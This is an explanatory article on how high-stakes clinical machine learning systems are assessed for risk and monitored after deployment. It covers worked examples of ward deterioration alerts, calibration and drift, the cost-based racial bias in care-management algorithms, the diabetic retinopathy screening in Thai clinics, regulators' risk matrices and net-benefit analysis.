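# Risk assessment and continuous improvement for reliable machine learning in high-stakes domains

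## What does reliability mean when errors can injure people?

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks use it to decide on loans, and hospitals use it to predict which patients are about to get worse. In a hospital, a wrong prediction can leave someone without treatment for hours. Risk assessment means finding out, before a system goes into use, how it could injure people, how likely that is and how bad the injury would be. Continuous improvement means monitoring the system once it is in use and correcting it when the patients, the staff's habits or the data change.

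Reliability engineering, the discipline behind safe bridges and nuclear plants, is older than machine learning. Its aim is to ensure that a product performs as intended, without failure and within stated limits. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, applied this idea to machine learning, where a reliable system consistently behaves as specified and is not prone to error. Reliability can therefore be judged only against a specification. For a medical device, the specification starts from the intended use, which is the stated purpose, users, patients and conditions for which the maker designed and tested the device. An alert that works well for adults on a surgical ward may or may not work for children.

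### From a patient's data to an alert

Most of the systems at issue are supervised models. A developer gathers past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe a typical model, eCARTv5, in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. They trained it on 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals to predict whether a patient would be transferred to intensive care or die on the ward within 24 hours, using 97 inputs such as age, vital signs, laboratory values and nurses' records. For a new patient, the model computes a probability from the current values of these inputs. The software converts the probability to a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it whenever a new observation enters the record.

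Before a predicted probability can guide care, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system raises an alert or recommends an action. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that this choice is medical rather than statistical, because every threshold implies a trade-off between the harm of false alarms and the benefit of correct ones. A threshold of *t* treats the harm of one false alarm as *t*/(1 − *t*) times the benefit of one correct alarm, so a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. When clinicians from several countries discussed how likely cancer must be to justify advanced surgery on an ovarian tumour, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, while a 40% threshold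 means accepting up to three for every two cancers.

### A ward alert in numbers

In this invented example, a hospital uses an alert that predicts intensive care or death within 24 hours. Of 10,000 admissions, 500 patients would deteriorate in this way. The alert has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 400 of those 500 patients and misses 100. Its specificity is 90%, so of the 9,500 stable patients, it does not flag 8,550 but wrongly flags 950. A nurse who answers an alert wants to know how often alerts are right. This is the positive predictive value, which here is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%.

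Now suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 would deteriorate, and that the model, its sensitivity and its specificity stay exactly as they were.

| | 500 would deteriorate | 200 would deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 400 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 40 |
| False alerts | 950 | 980 |
| Positive predictive value | about 30% | about 14% |

An alert is now half as likely to be correct, although the software has not changed. There are more stable patients, who trigger the false alerts, and the group that triggers true alerts has shrunk by more than half.

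Real figures look much like the first column. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays, 4.6% of which ended in deterioration. One of the scores, eCARTv5, raised an alert in 12.9% of stays at its high-risk threshold and caught 76.1% of the deteriorations, which works out to a specificity of about 90% and a positive predictive value of about 27%. The paper's affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART. These results depend heavily on the unit of counting, because a patient receives many scores during a stay. When Edelson and colleagues evaluated single scores instead of whole stays, sensitivity at the same threshold was only 42.5%.

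Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases. In the larger retrospective test by Churpek and colleagues, raising it from a score of 93 to 97 increased the positive predictive value from 9.0% to 14.2% but reduced sensitivity from 51.8% to 38.6%.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Sensitivity and specificity are measured at a single threshold. Discrimination describes how well a model ranks patients independently of any threshold, and is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration describes how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed rates of deterioration. If a model is well calibrated, about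 ten in every hundred patients given a 10% risk will deteriorate.

A model can have good discrimination or good calibration without the other. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100. This leaves the order of the patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but no predicted risk is above 1%. On the hypothetical ward, an alert with a 5% threshold would never sound. Conversely, a model that gives each of the 10,000 patients a 5% risk predicts 500 deteriorations, which matches the 500 that occur. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a nurse decide whom to visit first.

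Milder versions occur in practice. Van Calster and colleagues tested an ovarian cancer model on 894 women and found an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more cancers than the model had predicted. Calibration can also worsen over time while discrimination stays almost the same. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation, including a model that predicts deterioration within 24 hours. In that model's first six months of use, its AUROC barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.81. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate, fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and its predictions became too high on average. Monitoring only the AUROC would have largely missed these changes. With a fixed threshold, predictions that are too high can send staff to patients who do not need them.

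### Hazard, harm and risk

None of these measures accounts for injury. Makers of medical devices describe it using terms from ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), an international standard. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standard also counts damage to property and the environment as harm, but in what follows, harm means only injury or damage to a person, including injury from delayed or withheld care.

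On the hypothetical ward, a missed alert is a hazard. It causes harm only if treatment comes late and the patient is worse off for it, so the 100 missed cases are not 100 injuries. A nurse may notice the falling blood pressure anyway, and a ward without the alert would overlook some of the same patients. The probability of harm from a missed alert is the 1% of admissions in which the alert misses a deteriorating patient, multiplied by the chance that the miss leads to injury. That chance depends more on the ward than on the model. It may be small where nurses measure vital signs every hour, but large where they have come to assume that a patient without an alert is stable, which makes the same software riskier there.

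The 950 false alerts are also hazards. Edelson and colleagues note that staff tend to ignore tools with many false alarms, or use nursing time and intensive care beds for the wrong patients. Raising the alert threshold reduces this risk but increases the risk of missed cases, and a hospital cannot use the AUROC to decide which risk to accept.

### When patients stop resembling the data

Statistical learning usually assumes that future cases come from the same source as the training data. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that this is rarely true in medicine. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to in use. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after deployment. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips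 and colleagues, 2022) sorts the causes of a drop in performance by what has changed.

A model's inputs can change from one health system to another. In one of the three systems where Churpek and colleagues tested eCARTv5, trends in respiratory rate were missing more often, probably because staff recorded the rate less often. The highest respiratory rate of the previous 24 hours was the model's most important input. The AUROC in that system was 0.81, compared with 0.86 and 0.87 in the other two, but the study does not establish that the missing data caused the difference.

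The outcome can become rarer or more common. Across the seven hospital campuses that Edelson and colleagues studied, between 1.3% and 5.5% of stays included a transfer from ward to intensive care. If the invented alert had to predict only these transfers and kept its sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value would be about 32% at the campus with the highest transfer rate and under 10% at the campus with the lowest. In practice, sensitivity and specificity often change too, because a campus with fewer emergencies probably also has a different mix of patients.

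The relation between inputs and outcome can also change. Feng and colleagues give the example of an alert for sudden low blood pressure in a hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating it. The same medication history then predicts a different later blood pressure. This kind of shift is hard to notice because it appears only in the outcomes, while each patient's input data can look ordinary.

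Real events rarely fit a single category. During the coronavirus pandemic, new diagnosis codes entered hospital records. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, the mix of codes and the relationships between them both changed, and models trained on older records performed worse from 2020 onwards.

### What an average hides

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom a system classifies correctly, can be a misleading summary of reliability. On the invented ward, the alert's accuracy is 89.5%. A system that never raised an alert would score 95%, because 9,500 of the 10,000 patients stay stable, but it would miss all 500 who deteriorate. If the number of deteriorating patients falls from 500 to 200, the alert's accuracy rises slightly to 89.8%, even though its positive predictive value halves.

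An average can hide a group for whom the system works badly, even if it uses a better measure than accuracy. Saria and Subbaswamy trace this problem to training data with few examples from some groups. Suppose 50 of the 500 deteriorating patients belong to such a group, and the alert catches 20 of them and 380 of the other 450. Overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it is 40% for the small group. Petersen and colleagues class biased data and fragile models as systematic faults, comparable to ordinary software bugs, so the same error can be expected to recur in similar patients until someone changes the system.

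Another problem is underspecification, which means that modern training procedures can produce many models that perform equally well on data like the training data but differently elsewhere. Petersen and colleagues note that which model a developer gets can depend on something as trivial as the random number used to start training. A high score on held-out data from the same hospital therefore doesn't show whether a model will also perform well elsewhere.

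The gap between accuracy and reliability also appears in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing code or managing databases on their own. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They measured whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, withstands changed conditions, warns of its own failures and limits the damage when it fails. They excluded the last measure from their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent on average.

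### Prevention, identification and maintenance

No single test can show that a system is reliable, so the work has to continue after testing. Saria and Subbaswamy took three tasks from reliability engineering: preventing failures, identifying them when they occur, and fixing them (maintenance).

Prevention happens before and during development. Developers check whether the data can answer the question, measure performance in each group that matters, and document the intended use so that nobody applies the model to something else. Saria and Subbaswamy also want developers to anticipate likely shifts in the data and build models that withstand them. Developers more commonly adjust a model with data from the place where it will run, but they cannot collect data from every future hospital or from future years.

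Identification begins once the system is running. For each new patient, software can check whether the training data contained similar people and whether the model was accurate for them. If either check fails, the system can withhold its output, which is called abstention. These checks assess one patient at a time, so detecting a slow decline in performance across thousands of patients requires other methods.

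Maintenance was the least developed of the three in 2019, and Saria and Subbaswamy described it as a largely open problem. Developers had no settled way to tell when a model needs an update, or to update it without losing something it had learned earlier. Kopanitsa's four systems show why maintenance is necessary. All four met their acceptance criteria before deployment, but their performance then drifted from those results, although nobody had changed a model, a threshold or an intended use. The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patient population.

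## How do these systems come to cause harm?

A wrong score can harm a patient only through the care that follows. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) divides the path to harm into five stages: an upstream vulnerability, the model's behaviour, the human response, the decision about care, and the harm itself.

On the invented ward, night staff might record breathing rates less often than staff did in the hospitals that supplied the training data. This vulnerability could lead the model to give a patient with failing lungs a 3% risk, below the alert threshold of 5%. Seeing no alert, the nurse might assume that the patient is stable and leave the next check until morning, when the patient needs a ventilator. The developer could prevent this by making the software withhold its score when the breathing rate is missing, and the hospital could prevent it by requiring checks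 every four hours whatever the score.

Sebin and Sebin propose a checkpoint, or gate, for each stage.

| Stage | Question at the gate | Signs of trouble | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | Are the target, data and measurements valid? | Missing values, disputed labels, groups with few patients | Delay the launch, revise the data or target |
| Model behaviour | Is the model reliable in this hospital? | More errors locally or in one group | Restrict use, revalidate, go back to an earlier version |
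| Human response | Can staff question and override the output? | Unanswered alerts, agreement with wrong advice | Redesign the alerts, settle who answers them |
| Decision | Can the service absorb the extra work? | Longer waits, more tests and referrals | Change the threshold, add capacity |
| Harm | Do incident reports allow anyone to learn from them? | Injuries and near misses per use | Contain, investigate, correct or withdraw |

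Real events can skip stages or return to earlier ones. The gates are also untested as a set, because Sebin and Sebin selected their literature to illustrate the pathway and have not tried the scheme in a hospital. The scheme is more useful for locating a failure than for proving that a gate would have stopped it.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Every supervised model learns to predict a target, the recorded outcome that its developers chose. If the target is a poor substitute for what clinicians care about, an accurate model can direct help to the wrong people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses.

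The team obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At any score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than White patients.

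The problem was the algorithm's target, which was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Race was not an input. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to care that poor patients face even when insured, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination. A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore underestimate illness in Black patients, and a calibration check against spending will not reveal the problem.

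To measure the effect, the team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing what the model predicts would not necessarily close that gap. When the team trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total costs and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions.

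Doctors, who could influence enrolment, corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It and the researchers tried a new target that combined health with cost. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores under the old target, and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%. More recently, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the same problem. AEquity identified the least biased of three possible targets using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, so a developer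 could make this check before training a full model.

The ward alert's target is also questionable. The alert predicts intensive care or death, but whether a patient goes to intensive care depends partly on whether a bed is free and a doctor asks for it. A patient who needed intensive care, did not get it and survived is labelled stable in the training data. If this happens more often to one group of patients, the alert will learn to underestimate their risk.

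### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Even with a sound target, a model can rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

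A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Much of the combined score therefore came from telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images themselves, reached 0.861. On X-rays from Indiana, where telling those two hospitals apart was no help, the model's AUROC was 0.815.

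Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. It relied partly on the labels that mark the left or right side of the body.

Indiana's X-rays included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and each hospital's images were labeled differently, so the lower score there could have had other causes. To address this, the team assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training hospitals, in which 5% had pneumonia overall. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the resulting model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model scored higher at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

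No hospital used these models on patients. If one had, a patient with pneumonia could have received a low score because the X-ray resembled those from a place where the disease was rare. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes similar cases. One skin cancer model was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and a hip fracture model used the type of scanner and whether staff had marked the scan as urgent. Finding such shortcuts usually requires testing on images from elsewhere, but the paper cites a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of medical imaging algorithms had tested them on outside data.

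### Poor images and slow networks

Some failures arise from the room where staff use the system. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. To screen for it, nurses in Thailand photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google built a system that could assess an image in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 Thai clinics.

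The developers had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. This form of abstention is a sensible precaution against wrong answers. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to an MIT Technology Review article, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload every image, and one clinic screened only ten patients in two hours on a slow connection.

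The precaution had replaced the risk of a wrong answer with the risk of a delayed one. A patient who cannot take a day off work or has no car may never make the second trip, and a missed appointment can leave the disease untreated. During the study, Google's researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside patients' records, instead of every patient with a rejected image getting an automatic referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

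The model was accurate, but the practical problems were harder to solve. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a study partly funded by Google, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and specificity was about 95% for both. A 2022 comment in The Lancet Digital Health, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, noted that there were still no validated solutions for slow connections or for problems with cameras and their operators. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, looking back on the Thai work, reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected because of their quality. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that the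 system has since screened more than 200,000 people worldwide, and that one lesson learned was that data quality matters more than volume.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) had already listed both parts of this problem: systems that cannot handle tilted or noisy images, and systems that nobody tests in realistic conditions. The Thai clinics show why a hospital should count the patients who get no result from a system as well as those who get a wrong one.

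### Alerts that staff stop answering

An alert helps only if someone responds to it. On the invented ward, seven in ten alerts are false, and one patient can set off the same alert many times. Ancker and colleagues (2017), cited by Sebin and Sebin, found that clinicians using a decision support system accepted fewer alerts as the alerts repeated. Newer software has the same problem. In a colonoscopy study by Huang and colleagues (2026), doctors became less responsive to repeated computer prompts over a sequence of procedures.

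Even a modest decline in how often nurses respond promptly to alerts affects patients. Suppose the ward's nurses at first answer 90% of alerts promptly, but only 60% after six months, at the same rate for true and false alerts. The model still flags 400 of the 500 deteriorating patients, but the number who get a prompt response falls from 360 to 240. The model's sensitivity remains 80%, so the hospital will miss the decline unless it also records what nurses do after an alert.

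A nurse may rightly ignore a fifth alert about a patient whom a doctor is already treating, so a falling response rate does not prove harm. Staff may also make the opposite error and follow wrong advice. This is called automation bias, and researchers have studied it in controlled experiments. Sebin and Sebin note that having someone sort alerts before they reach doctors reduces the number doctors see but can move the work to other staff.

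### Correct outputs that overload a service

Sebin and Sebin also describe a hypothetical case in which nobody ignores the model and its detection improves, but care gets worse. A lower threshold finds more cases, but the extra referrals exceed what specialists can handle, so everyone waits longer.

Lowering the ward's alert threshold can mean that fewer deteriorating patients are reached in time. Suppose a response team visits every patient with an alert and can reach 1,500 patients in time for every 10,000 admissions. At the original threshold there are 1,350 alerts, so the team reaches all 400 correctly flagged patients. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the system flags 450 deteriorating patients instead of 400, but false alerts double from 950 to 1,900, for a total of 2,350 alerts. The team can answer only 64% of them in time. If it cannot tell which alerts are true, it reaches about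 287 of the deteriorating patients in time, and the other 163 wait too long despite a correct alert.

False alerts cause most of the overload here, but correct alerts can also overload specialists where they are scarce. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes, around 200 retinal specialists, and a goal of screening 60% of people with diabetes each year. In the study by Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, 31.5% of patients were referred for suspected disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. At that rate, the national goal would produce about 850,000 referrals a year, or more than 4,000 for each retinal specialist. Other eye doctors could take some of these referrals, but faster screening shortens the wait for treatment only if doctors are available to treat the patients it finds.

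### Why there is no injury rate

None of these cases includes a count of injuries. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who would qualify for extra help, but not what happened to the people who missed out. Zech and colleagues worked with stored images. The researchers in Thailand documented delays and unnecessary trips, but did not report how many people lost sight because of them. The cases show that the mechanisms exist, and some show how large the error was, but nobody can use them to calculate the number of injuries per thousand uses.

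An error rate does not measure harm, since not every error injures someone. Sebin and Sebin describe a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where researchers examined several stages from advice to patient outcomes. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations entered the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system. Harmful advice was therefore far more common than detectable harm, although a trial of that size could miss rare injuries.

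Regulators receive reports of injuries involving AI devices, but these reports do not include how often the devices were used, and they rarely separate the model's contribution from that of the hardware or staff. Sebin and Sebin want each report to record the software version, the output, what the user did next, how badly the patient was hurt and, where possible, the number of times the device was used.

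## How does the setting change what counts as a risk?

The same model errors can injure people in one setting and not in another, because the harm depends on what the model's output is used to decide. Suppose an emergency department uses software to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, with the same error rates as the ward alert. Of 10,000 patients, 500 have a collapsed lung. The software flags 400 of them, misses 100, and wrongly flags 950 of the other 9,500.

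The hospital could use this software to order the queue of X-rays waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist still reads every image, but the flagged ones move to the front. If the software misses a case, the harm to that patient is a longer wait. In a batch of 100 X-rays, about 14 move ahead, so a missed case that would on average have been 50th in line is now about 57th. At five minutes per image, that adds about half an hour. False alarms cause most of this delay, and they hold up other unflagged patients too. The radiologist's reading corrects both kinds of error, so lasting harm occurs only if someone gets much worse while waiting.

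If the software instead advises the doctor who reads the X-ray, the doctor may send a patient home because the software missed something. Suppose doctors working alone would spot 90 of the 100 cases that the software misses. If automation bias leads them to dismiss a third of those 90, then 40 patients go home untreated instead of 10. Some could be in danger within hours, though a second reading or a return visit can still catch the error. False alarms now harm the flagged patients themselves, because a doctor who believes one may order an unnecessary scan or insert a chest drain, which can cause irreversible injury.

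The hospital could also let the software discharge every patient it does not flag, without a doctor seeing the image. All 100 missed patients would go home. They can get worse just as quickly, and the hospital discovers the error only if they return in time. A false alarm is almost harmless in this use, because the 950 patients see a doctor, as they would have without the software. Lowering the threshold would therefore make the discharge software safer with little harm to patients, but with the advisory software it would lead to more unnecessary drains.

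### The device regulators' matrix

Regulators also sort medical software by its use. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, sets out the best-known scheme. It classifies software by combining how serious the patient's condition is with how much the software's output counts in the decision about care.

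A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. In a serious condition, errors can lead to unnecessary procedures or irreversible harm, but treatment is not normally time-critical. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and need only minor treatment. On the other axis, software can "treat or diagnose", which means its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It can also "drive" care by helping with a diagnosis, sorting patients by urgency or spotting early signs of disease, or "inform" care without triggering any action soon.

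| Condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact on patients. The ward alert checks for early signs of a life-threatening decline, so it drives care for a critical condition and falls in category III. The X-ray software that discharges patients makes the diagnosis itself, which puts it in category IV.

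IMDRF's examples show how much the use of software affects its risk category. Software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV, but software that photographs the lesion to supplement a doctor's other information is in category III. Software that predicts a person's risk of disease is in category III for colorectal cancer in a high-risk population, category II for stroke or heart disease, and category I for migraine in healthy people.

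The matrix has three weaknesses for judging risk. First, it puts sorting patients by urgency and helping with a diagnosis in the same column, so the X-ray software is in category III whether it orders the queue or advises the doctor, even though only the second use is likely to lead to an unnecessary drain. Second, it leaves out error rates. An alert that misses 20% of cases gets the same category as one that misses 60% if their makers state the same intended use. The matrix therefore ranks how much is at stake, which is closer to severity than to risk. Third, the category depends on the use the maker states, so a hospital that starts using queue software to discharge patients raises the risk without changing the category.

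### What IMDRF added in 2025

Regulators still use the matrix. According to IMDRF's *Implementation Report* (2026), regulators in the EU, China, Australia, Brazil and several other countries say they apply it fully, while those in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea apply it in part. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has a two-axis grid for generative devices.

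IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), the newest final text on software risk, supplements the matrix. Its central principle is that two otherwise identical products are different devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. Makers should describe who uses the software, where and how early in a patient's care they use it, and how independently it operates.

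One of IMDRF's examples resembles the discharge software. A program searches health records for people with prediabetes and shows a clinician only those above a threshold, so nobody reviews the rest. IMDRF still considers the risk fairly low, because prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. Doctors have much less time to act on a collapsed lung, so the same degree of autonomy is far more dangerous in the emergency department.

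Software that relieves pain is another example. If it fails, cancer patients who also take painkillers still have another treatment. For people with arthritis who cannot take painkillers, the software is a single point of failure, meaning that nothing else prevents harm if it fails. Adding a trained user does not always lower the risk. If doctors as well as patients see the results of software that tracks heart failure, the doctors may notice what patients miss, but the software then has to present those results clearly to two very different groups.

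IMDRF also notes that experts have no agreed way to estimate how often software will fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and, if possible, estimating the other factors that determine whether a failure leads to harm. For a missed patient on the ward, those factors include how often nurses take vital signs and whether they rely on the alert. An assessor who follows this advice examines the setting closely, but assigns the same failure probability to a model that misses one case in five as to one that misses one in fifty.

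IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) lists poor performance and calibration in a context that differs from the validation setting as a risk of AI devices. Consultation on the draft closed in July 2026.

### Weighing the errors with net benefit

The matrix cannot show whether a particular model does more good than harm. Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed for prediction models in 2006, is a way to estimate this. It counts the correct alerts and subtracts the false ones, after weighting each false alarm by how bad it is compared with the good that a correct alert does:

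net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

In this formula, *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold probability, the risk at which acting and not acting seem equally good. At *t* = 10%, one correct alert offsets nine false alarms.

Suppose the ward raises its threshold from 5% to 10% and, for simplicity, the alert still flags the same patients. Its 950 false alarms then offset the value of about 106 of its 400 correct alerts, leaving 294. Dividing by 10,000 admissions gives a net benefit of about 0.029, the same as for an alert that catches 294 deteriorating patients and raises no false alarms. Sending the response team to all 10,000 patients would catch all 500 who deteriorate, but the 9,500 unnecessary visits would reduce the net benefit to about −0.056, which is worse than the zero from responding to nobody.

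The next table keeps the alert's results fixed and changes only the relative cost of the errors.

| Threshold probability | False alarms worth accepting per correct alert | Net benefit of the alert | Net benefit of responding to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.029 | −0.056 |
| 30% | about 2.3 | −0.001 | −0.357 |

The alert is the best of the three options only if the threshold probability lies between about 1.2% and 29.6%. The upper limit is the alert's positive predictive value. If the team should act only on risks above that, the average flagged patient's risk is too low to justify a visit. The lower limit is the risk among patients without an alert, 100 in 8,650. If a risk that small justifies a visit, the team should visit everyone.

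The X-ray software has the same error counts, so the same limits apply when it discharges patients. Suppose the hospital decides that sending home one patient with a collapsed lung is as bad as 200 unnecessary consultations with a doctor, which corresponds to a threshold probability of about 0.5%. The software avoids 8,550 unnecessary consultations, but its 100 misses are as bad as 20,000 unnecessary consultations. If doctors would catch every case, it is better for them to see everyone. To change that result, the software would have to miss at most 42 of the 500 cases without raising more false alarms. The same software could still be well worth using to advise doctors.

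Net benefit depends on the choice of threshold, which is a value judgement that patients might make differently from staff. If ward staff disagreed about the threshold as much as the clinicians in the ovarian cancer example, the alert's net benefit would be 0.035 at their lowest threshold (5%) and −0.023 at their highest (40%).

Overall net benefit also doesn't show whom the errors affect. A miss harms a deteriorating patient, while a false alarm mostly burdens nurses and the patients waiting for them. In the earlier example of a small group, the alert caught 40% of deteriorating patients in that group and 84% of the others. Its net benefit is still 0.029, the same as if it had caught 80% in both groups. A hospital should calculate net benefit for each group as well as for everyone.

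Net benefit also assumes that staff act on every alert. If nurses answer only 60% of alerts promptly, and late responses do neither good nor harm, the ward's net benefit falls from 0.029 to 0.018. A standard calculation from the model's predictions would not include that loss.

### Aviation

The more severe a failure would be, the less often aviation regulators allow it to happen. Under European guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so no developer could show that a learned component meets this limit through test flights alone.

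The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications by the role they leave to people. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 the two work together. In its latest draft guidance, EASA extends this scheme to Level 3, advanced automation in which the human user may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation. The X-ray software is roughly Level 1 when it advises a doctor and Level 3 when it discharges patients.

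EASA has not finished turning this into rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers Levels 1 and 2 (Aviacionaldia, 2025, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*). The work also responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the guidance that includes Level 3 as a proposed issue.

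### Road vehicles

Carmakers distinguish between a part that breaks and a part that works as designed but is not good enough. The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics, such as a short circuit in the brake controller. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, because a function has limits or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, a camera system may fail to recognise a pedestrian against low sunlight. ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and the aim is to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous situations. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before agreeing on a full standard.

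Most harm from the ward alert is of the kind that ISO 21448 covers. When the alert misses 100 patients, it is working as the developer delivered it, with 80% sensitivity. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers often confuse safety with meeting a specification. In her example, an automated car must get into the correct lane before a turn, which it can do by cutting in front of someone. It therefore needs a separate safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if that would force other road users to brake, speed up or swerve beyond a set limit.

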